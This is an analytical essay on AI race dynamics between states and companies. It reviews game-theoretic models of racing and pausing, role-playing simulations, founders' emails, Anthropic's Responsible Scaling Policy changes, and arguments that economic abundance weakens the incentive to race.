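When the winner takes everything, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. When the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, it barely becomes an assurance game, because a state should pause only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will too. Greater fear of disaster does more to encourage pausing. If the harm from a disaster is five times the value of winning, a state needs to be only 20 per cent sure.

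Roussel and colleagues express this as two thresholds for each state. If s is the safety level of racing, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the chance that the rival wins when both make the same choice, a state does best to pause:

- against a pausing rival, if C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1
- against a racing rival, if C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Comparing the thresholds for the two states gives four possible "worlds". These are the values of C that produce each one when σ is 0.1:

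| World | Level, W = 1 | Level, W = 0.7 | Lead of 0.2, W = 1 | Lead of 0.2, W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption:** both race | below 1.6 | below 0.8 | below 1.4 | below 0.6 |
| **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | never | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| **Trust:** both may pause or both may race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | never |
| **Safe Harmony:** both pause | above 8.9 | above 5.9 | above 3.6 | above 2.2 |

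Every threshold falls when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If σ is 0.2, the thresholds for level rivals with W at 1 fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race.

A clear lead has mixed effects. The frontrunner can pause whatever the laggard does, so neither has to trust the other, but if C is moderate, the laggard tries to overtake. Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in human participants who were behind.

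Roussel and colleagues present their model as an advance on Armstrong's because it allows a disaster to be much worse than losing the race. This changes less than it seems to, since low enmity in Armstrong's model has the same effect. On a common scale, enmity e equals W/(1 + C), so a winner's advantage W of 1 and a disaster penalty C of 9 correspond to an enmity of 0.1. The larger changes are the all-or-nothing choice and the addition of luck.

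A pause in this model is also much better than any real moratorium is likely to be, because two states that pause still eventually get a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. If a pause only delayed the work, or made the superintelligence only somewhat safer, it would be worth less and both thresholds would rise.

The paper argues that governments are coming to see C as higher. It cites a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration signed by 28 countries at Bletchley Park, and President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety tests. But people can worry about a disaster and still worry more about losing to a rival. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

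### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China would be in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two premises that people who want to race already accept: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They then argue that these premises make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

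- A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system was finished. It might not attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave the leader any time for safety.
- An AI could overwhelm every other military only if it improved extremely fast, and that is when people would find it hardest to control.
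- Whoever controlled such a system would also have overwhelming power over their own country, so a democracy that won might not remain one.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would not want to build superintelligence. To illustrate this, they give each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification of a rival's restraint would not have to be perfect.

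They also describe a case in which a frightened state would build anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will accept the 10 per cent risk.

The argument applies only to people who accept both premises. A government that expects a large but not decisive advantage, or thinks control will be easy, can race without contradicting itself. A greedy government may want the advantage even if nobody threatens it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the first premise in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that the case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more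 likely to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how either side could be right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the report's model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by c.

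Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and costs c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, and in an assurance game if c exceeds the gain. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20.

| Payoff to a country that | c = 10, rival careful | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 30, rival careful | c = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
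| **is careful** | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| **accelerates** | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

If c is 30, a country should be careful if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be. If c is 100, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure. But if it knows that its rival is accelerating, it should always accelerate too, however large c is, because it bears all of c either way. The RAND model therefore has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. In Roussel's model the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a state that pauses lowers the risk in proportion to its chance of winning anyway. The two models differ on whether one country's caution reduces the risk while the other races, and neither offers evidence for its assumption. Roussel's assumption seems better suited to a race that the careful side might still win, and RAND's to one in which a single reckless project is enough to cause the harm.

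The RAND report concludes that countries will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risk. Even if each country privately believes that acceleration is too dangerous, they will not stop if each thinks its rival disagrees. The report's model supports only part of this conclusion, because it assumes that the two countries see the same risks and rewards. Baliga and Sjöström's game, in which each country is unsure what its rival wants, is better evidence that private doubts can escalate into a race.

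In another version, the countries choose again each round and earn income until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, both do so from then on. This threat can keep them careful if AGI is probably far off and two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two racing ones. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, because a country that accelerates has less future income to lose and the prize for winning counts for more.

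### Races without a finish line

These models all end when somebody wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that develop AI indefinitely and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm makes more money as its own systems improve and less as its rival's do.

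When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they pace themselves. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but never rules out racing.

The firms in this model care only about profit, so the risk may have to be considerable before they slow down. Suppose that racing side by side would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing to match that research would lower their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so it would leave them better off than racing only if the risk of disaster were above roughly 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also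 counted the harm to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong's result that knowledge is dangerous. The results differ because rivals can do different things with the knowledge in each model. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can only learn how much safety they need to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speeding up and respond, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. If a firm can hide its latest systems for a while, it can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the truth for developers that watch each other over years.

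Robert Trager and his co-authors, some of them connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), have built several related models of races for risky technologies. In a 2022 model, developers can learn more by waiting. A 2023 model covers how the price of compute and subsidies for safety affect a race, and a 2024 model covers how developers invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's abilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, each developer's neglect of the danger it imposes on others, and the contest itself. This division is useful because an agreement between rivals would do little about impatience.

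### People playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that simulates an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without seeing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their actions secret, and they have scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides the results of the teams' actions. At the end, a dice roll determines whether the most advanced AI is safe, with better odds for teams that have done the safety research.

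In games simulating an AI race, company teams often told governments that safety was important and then neglected it themselves. Teams stole each other's research, and two or more often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one usually broke the agreement. The facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy its system a chance to delay for safety. No team took it, though many players knew a good deal about the dangers.

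This looks like the Preemption world, but it is weak evidence that real developers would behave the same way. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players largely through their own networks, and five of the sessions took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The game's design also made this result more likely. Teams were playing to win, and the facilitator privately asked each party to an agreement whether it would comply or cheat. The game was also about to end, and players who gambled with humanity on the last turn risked losing only a game. The sessions are more useful for showing moves that the models leave out, such as theft, sabotage and attacks on the leader.

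### Two players and a known prize

Most of the models have two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two players by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Most of those projects were probably never contenders, so the number of serious racers lies somewhere between two and 72. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a pause. They also acknowledge that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest. In Intelligence Rising, American elections often upset agreements.

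The value of winning the race is also uncertain. The RAND report assumes that some country is bound to develop AGI and that being first is worth more than being second, but it concedes that the second country might do better by copying the first. If AI improves gradually, several countries may stay roughly level, with none gaining a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this, which would remove much of the reason to race. The loser may also keep developing AI after the race is over. Roussel's model stops at the first superintelligence, so it leaves out the danger from a second one built in haste by a state that has just lost.

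Nobody has measured the payoffs, and some conclusions depend heavily on them. In Roussel's model, for example, the same number, 0.15, sets both the danger of racing and the speed it gains. A government might instead believe that racing gives the same boost in speed but carries a risk of only 1 per cent. If the rivals are level and the winner takes everything, that government would join a pausing rival only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 38 times as bad as a safe win would be good, up from 1.6 times. Two governments that feared extinction equally could therefore be playing different games, because one thought its engineers could prevent it.

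## How far fear explains what AI developers do

If its rivals slow down, an AI developer that races only out of fear will slow down too, while one that races for money or status may speed up because it faces less competition. While everyone is racing, the two behave in much the same way, and a developer with less flattering motives has good reason to say it is acting out of fear, as the Athenian envoys did.

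### Telling fear from other motives

Besides fear, a developer may want profit, the satisfaction of building the technology, or the status and power of being first. These motives would be easier to tell apart in two situations than in the race itself.

| Main motive | If every serious rival verifiably held back | If the developer had a long lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | It would hold back too | It would spend some of the lead on safety |
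| **Profit** | It would press on and take the rivals' customers | It might slow down, if its customers had nowhere better to go |
| **Building the technology** | It would press on | It would press on |
| **Rank** | It would press on until it was clearly first | It would refuse any deal that gave up the lead |

AI developers have never all held back at once, and their leads have been short, so most of the evidence comes from founders' private writing and from what companies have promised or given up. Few developers have only one motive, and Glaser's point that greedy states can also be afraid applies to companies.

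### OpenAI's founders and Google

OpenAI's founders left the fullest record. Elon Musk, who helped start the company in 2015 and left in 2018, later sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects years of private emails that the lawsuit made public. When the first emails were written, Google looked far ahead of everyone else. It had bought DeepMind, a London AI company run by Demis Hassabis, the year before.

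In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Altman gave two sentences to the possibility that neither side would build, which Nicholson, the officer who wanted a railway to Seistan, never considered.

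Musk's fear seems to have been real. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world. He guessed that its chance of success would pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He also thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The same habit led the Admiralty to plan for 21 German dreadnoughts when there would be ten. Musk had no public to impress, but he wanted his team to hire faster, which gave him some reason to exaggerate.

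The fear soon led OpenAI to raise its pay. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay first. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each, and the next day it added $100,000 to each offer. Two months later, when Greg Brockman, another founder, asked what to pay new recruits, Musk told him to go higher.

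Ambition showed when the founders discussed who would be in charge. By 2017 they had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute, and that a nonprofit could not raise it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the shares in a new for-profit company, the post of chief executive and control of the board. Someone who feared that one person might control AGI would normally want a company that no one person controlled. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk by email that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that Musk's own terms would let him create one. Musk had written that his control would be temporary, because the board would grow until he had about a quarter of the influence. He ended the talks within minutes of receiving their email.

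In that email, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had driven their own decisions. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. After almost two years of working closely together, these men still could not tell whether fear, money or power motivated their partners. Rival companies have much less evidence of each other's motives, and rival governments have even less.

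In early 2018 Musk warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance", which is a worry about rank. Brockman put safety first in his reply, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he wanted OpenAI to tell people that it would not destroy the world in a close race. Someone with those preferences is in an assurance game. But in the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

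The record is not neutral, because the two sides in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI chose much of what became public. OpenAI published a selection of emails in 2024 to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of cherry-picking passages from Brockman's private journal. But some of the emails embarrass the people who released them, and fear of Google recurs in what both sides wrote.

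OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared what Google would do with a monopoly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Whatever the founders' mixture of motives, each new company added a competitor, and in most versions of Armstrong's model, each new team makes a disaster more likely.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, allows a more direct test of the company's motives because it sets out what Anthropic would do with a long lead. Until February 2026 the rules did not depend on what rivals did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

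Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that unconditional promise. The company's reason was a "collective action problem". If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without them, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its new promises depend on what its competitors do:

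| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
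| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are level and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | None |

The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as those able to bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

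A security seeker might well write rules like these, since it would hold back when its rivals did, or when it was far enough ahead to do so safely. A company that cared only about profit or rank would have no reason to promise a delay while in the lead.

Such a promise requires little sacrifice, however, if its conditions are almost never met. In the simple game discussed earlier, a party should hold back if it is two-thirds sure that its rival will. Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all its leading competitors at once. If it had four such competitors, was 90 per cent sure of each, and their conduct was independent, it would be only 66 per cent sure of all four. It also judges for itself whether its lead is still significant.

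Fear was only one reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another: under the old rules, a model that reached a danger threshold would trigger expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The fear also predated the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an insider who took significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

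The commercial motive is harder to rule out. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Investors who put in that much money expect growth, and they benefit from the argument that a careful company must stay at the front of the field to do any good.

Fear explains what Anthropic has done since February somewhat better than profit does. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises did not cover. Eleven days after the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training its next flagship model would start at least six weeks late. Eadicicco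 (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic did this without any proof that its rivals were restraining themselves. But six weeks is not long, and some smaller research continued.

Amodei's essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also contains a motive other than simple fear or greed. He argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Someone who believes this, and trusts his own choices more than other people's, will want to be among the builders even if his rivals mean well. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google. If every developer thinks it is the safest one to build AI, each will treat the others' progress as a danger, and a race can begin even though they all sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

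The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised this reasoning in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published two days later. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to win over recruits and customers. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's work on superintelligence also induces others to race towards it. He read Amodei as admitting that a company could set this example from second place or joint first. If so, wanting to set an example does not explain why Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that it sometimes had, but said that at other times it had not, and that it may have had no choice in some of its good decisions.

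### What American leaders say

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and has used the danger of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow down the country's geopolitical rivals. In September Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead.

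These statements express more than one motive. The commission wanted a crash programme so that the country would not lose. Trump boasted about a lead and promised to keep it, which expresses a concern with rank. A government that thinks it is well ahead also has less reason to fear slowing down a little.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case for racing in June 2024. He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime. This matches the prediction in the table at the start of this section for a country driven by fear.

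*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. He seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that Beijing would then accept American terms or Washington could disarm it without unbearable losses. He worried that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also help a dictator inside the United States. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The administration has also loosened export controls on advanced chips, which a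 badly frightened government would be unlikely to do.

American officials may still be afraid, but more of China than of AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Brockman had reversed the slogan in 2018, writing that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. Equally frightened people can disagree about whether to race, depending on whether they fear the rival or AI more.

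Governments are not yet the main competitors, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI in the United States. The government mostly buys from them, and in 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a foreign rival may not see much difference between an American company and its government. After DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to those of the United States. DeepMind's researchers were working in London on a scientific goal, but their success still gave the Chinese military cause for concern.

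### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They find little public sign that it is talking or behaving as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They also do not see the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

China's official plans mostly fit this view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy, including more than 90 per cent adoption of AI-equipped devices and AI agents by 2030. In January 2025 the vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, told the World Economic Forum at Davos that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "grey rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. Such speeches are weak evidence, since a greedy government would also want its rivals to believe them.

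Spending is harder to fake. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. A month earlier, Meta had said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025 alone. But American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips, so low spending may mean either that China does not want to race or that it can't.

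Some of the evidence that China wants to race comes from its government's ambitions. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to match the United States by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, with uses that included internal security and surveillance as well as farming and manufacturing. Chinese companies have set more ambitious goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a beginning and superintelligence as the final aim. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from that October, when NBC News reported that talk of superintelligence had begun in China and that some Americans were paying attention.

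Relying on public behaviour is also a problem, because a government that had begun a crash programme would have good reason to hide it, and one that was behind might do better to copy the leader than to announce a race. The case is still a good answer to the claim that Beijing already has its own Manhattan Project, since nobody has produced solid public evidence of one. But it is a much weaker reason to expect that China would hold back if it had all the chips it wanted.

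### Whether the story of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree, and add that some of these people probably believe what they say while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies that favour them. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's page about Musk and the company's legal structure included a statement that the United States must remain the global leader in AI.

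Interested parties have promoted such scares before, as the arms maker Mulliner did in 1909. The "missile gap" shows how a mistaken belief about a rival's strength can speed up a race. In the game discussed earlier, a Chinese government that put the chance of American restraint at 75 per cent would hold back. If talk of a Manhattan Project lowered its estimate to 60 per cent, it would race, and the Americans who had warned of a race would seem to have been right. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen even if China is not racing now.

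The main reply is that the United States and China would be rivals whatever anyone said about AI. They could fight over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. China's 2017 plan also came years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project. And an alarm can be partly true even if the person raising it stands to profit, as when Mulliner warned the Admiralty that Krupp was expanding, which it was.

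China was a real rival, but it also gave OpenAI's founders another argument for a change they already wanted. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's new plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project. Musk had told Brockman eight days earlier that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

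If American declarations of a race drive Chinese spending on the largest models, that spending should rise after the declarations, and Chinese officials should cite them as the reason. If rivalry between developers drives it, spending should follow the supply of chips and the success of competitors. Alibaba's large commitment came three months after the commission's report and a few weeks after DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable model, so its timing fits both explanations.

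## How abundance could weaken the reason to race

AI developers would have less reason to race if the runner-up could also expect to become very rich. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made this case in a 2018 talk in London and developed it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The title plays on the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler claims that the prospect of enormous growth would make rivals prefer a secure share to a fight over who gets the most.

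### A thousandfold expansion

Suppose two rivals each hold half of everything. If the total is fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. But if the total is about to grow, the harm a greedy rival does to the other depends on the size of the growth.

| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 0.75 each | 500 each |
| **One side takes 90 per cent of the total** | 1.35 and 0.15 | 900 and 100 |
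| **One side takes all the growth** | 1 and 0.5 | 999.5 and 0.5 |

If two rivals start with equal shares and the total grows by half, a rival left with 10 per cent ends up much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same 10 per cent makes it 200 times as rich.

Drexler measures how much people value wealth (their utility) on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling adds the same amount. If two sides each start with 0.5 and total wealth grows from 1 to 1,000, a side gains 6.9 in utility by ending with an equal share of 500 and 7.5 by taking 900. An equal share therefore brings 92 per cent of the benefit of taking nearly everything, compared with 41 per cent when the total grows by only half. A side that tries to take nearly everything also provokes resistance and may lose. Drexler concludes that, given this risk, each side does best to aim for a division that the others will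 accept as reasonably fair.

Growth has to come quickly to weaken the reason to race. At 3.5 per cent a year, which Drexler gives as typical of the world economy, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, which is too long to influence negotiations. He thinks AI could bring that expansion within the period that decision-makers plan for.

### What a bigger share is worth

Logarithmic utility supports this argument less than it seems to. If the total is Q, taking 90 per cent instead of half is worth ln(0.9Q) − ln(0.5Q) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59. Q cancels out, so the temptation is as large in a world a thousand times richer as it is now. It only looks small next to the ln 1,000, or about 6.9, that each side gains from the growth.

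Abundance shrinks the temptation to take the larger share only if extra wealth loses its value faster than it does under logarithmic utility. Economists often measure how quickly extra wealth loses value with a number γ (gamma), which is 0 if every extra dollar is worth the same and higher the less extra dollars matter to the rich. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1, and the utility function −1/c, where c is consumption, to γ = 2. When total wealth grows by a factor of Q, the value of taking the larger share changes by a factor of Q raised to the power 1 − γ.

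| γ | Value of taking 90 per cent instead of half, after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|
| **0** | 1,000 times larger |
| **0.7** | 8 times larger |
| **1** (logarithm) | Unchanged |
| **1.4** | 16 times smaller |
| **2** (−1/c) | 1,000 times smaller |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values of γ from 0.7 to 2, a range meant to cover the reasonable estimates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), people usually have a γ above 1, and US federal guidelines on weighing costs and benefits assume 1.4. The temptation would therefore probably shrink. But these estimates describe ordinary people's attitudes to money, and the founder of an AI company may be unusual. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", which would mean a low γ.

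Drexler reaches the same conclusion another way, in a footnote. Someone with $100,000 a year to spend would care far more about moving to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although both doublings add the same logarithmic utility. He infers that people judge an outcome relative to their situation when they choose, so the gap between 500 and 900 looks small from today. A γ of 2 would produce the same preference without this assumption, since it makes the doubling from $100,000 worth a thousand times as much as the doubling from $100 million. Only Drexler's explanation implies that people will care about the larger share again once they are used to being rich.

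For this reason, Drexler says that decision-makers must face what is in effect one choice covering the whole expansion. Ten doublings also make roughly a thousandfold increase, but if the rivals choose again at each doubling, an equal share adds 0.69 each time, while taking 90 per cent would add 1.28. Growth of 10 per cent a year would be extraordinary by historical standards, yet it comes to only 61 per cent over five years. A government that looks only five years ahead is therefore close to the case in which the total grows by half, where Drexler agrees that the incentives for greed remain strong.

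### Fighting or sharing

Whether growth prevents a fight depends on what happens to the growth if there is one. Take the logarithm again, and suppose that sharing gives each side 0.5 of a total of 1, while a fight gives the winner 0.9 and the loser 0.1. If p is a side's chance of winning, fighting pays when

p × ln 0.9 + (1 − p) × ln 0.1 > ln 0.5

which means when p is above ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 per cent.

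Now suppose the total is 1,000. If the winner takes 900 and shuts the loser out, so that the loser still has 0.1, fighting is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 94 per cent. But if the loser keeps a tenth of the new total, every outcome is a thousand times larger, the growth cancels out, and the threshold goes back to 73 per cent.

| Total if the sides share | If they fight, the winner and loser get | Fighting pays above (γ = 1) | Fighting pays above (γ = 2) |
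|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 73% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 and 0.1 | 94% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 900 and 100 | 73% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Never | Never |

A higher γ makes both sides more cautious but doesn't change this pattern. With γ at 2, thousandfold growth makes the winner's extra share a thousand times less valuable but also makes the loser's shortfall a thousand times less painful. Abundance therefore reduces the rivals' incentive to fight only if a fight would destroy it or keep it from the loser.

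If a fight would prevent the growth altogether, sharing can be the better choice even when the total grows far less than a thousandfold. Half of the larger total is worth more than certain victory once the total would grow more than 1.8 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the United States and China to compete, and perhaps sabotage each other, by default. They argue that a smaller fraction of what the two could safely produce together might be worth more than either could expect from winning. They also think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At the past rate of about 1 per cent a year, a century of progress multiplies average incomes by about 2.7, which is above the 1.8 threshold. Growth on Drexler's scale would also need a huge expansion of industry, with AI and robots doing most of the work.

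By contrast, a war that destroyed a fixed proportion of everything would deter the rivals equally well with or without growth. If it destroyed half, the winner would get 450 instead of 500 with growth, or 0.45 instead of 0.5 without it. Growth adds to deterrence only if the fight would destroy a larger share of that growth than war usually destroys.

These figures also assume that a side can have its share simply by choosing not to fight, when in fact its rival must choose the same. Suppose the total will be 1,000 and the loser will be shut out with 0.1. A side that grabs while the other is willing to share wins 80 per cent of the time, and if both grab, the chances are even. These are the expected values on the logarithmic scale:

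| Value to a side that | Rival shares | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **shares** | 6.2 | −0.5 |
| **grabs** | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Without growth, an 80 per cent chance of winning would make grabbing worthwhile even against a peaceful rival, so the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With growth, they are in an assurance game, and each must be about 69 per cent sure that the other will share for sharing to be worthwhile. Abundance removes greed as a reason to fight but leaves fear, which is more serious in one respect, because a side that wrongly trusts its rival loses its place in a far richer world.

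Growth also makes it easier to find a division that unequal rivals would both accept. If the loser of a fight kept a tenth of the total, a favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning would insist on at least 58 per cent. If the loser would be shut out of thousandfold growth, the favourite would settle for 15 per cent, and the weaker side would accept almost anything. Rivals can still fail to agree when nearly any division would benefit both, as the Texas oil owners did.

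### Growth as a gamble with survival

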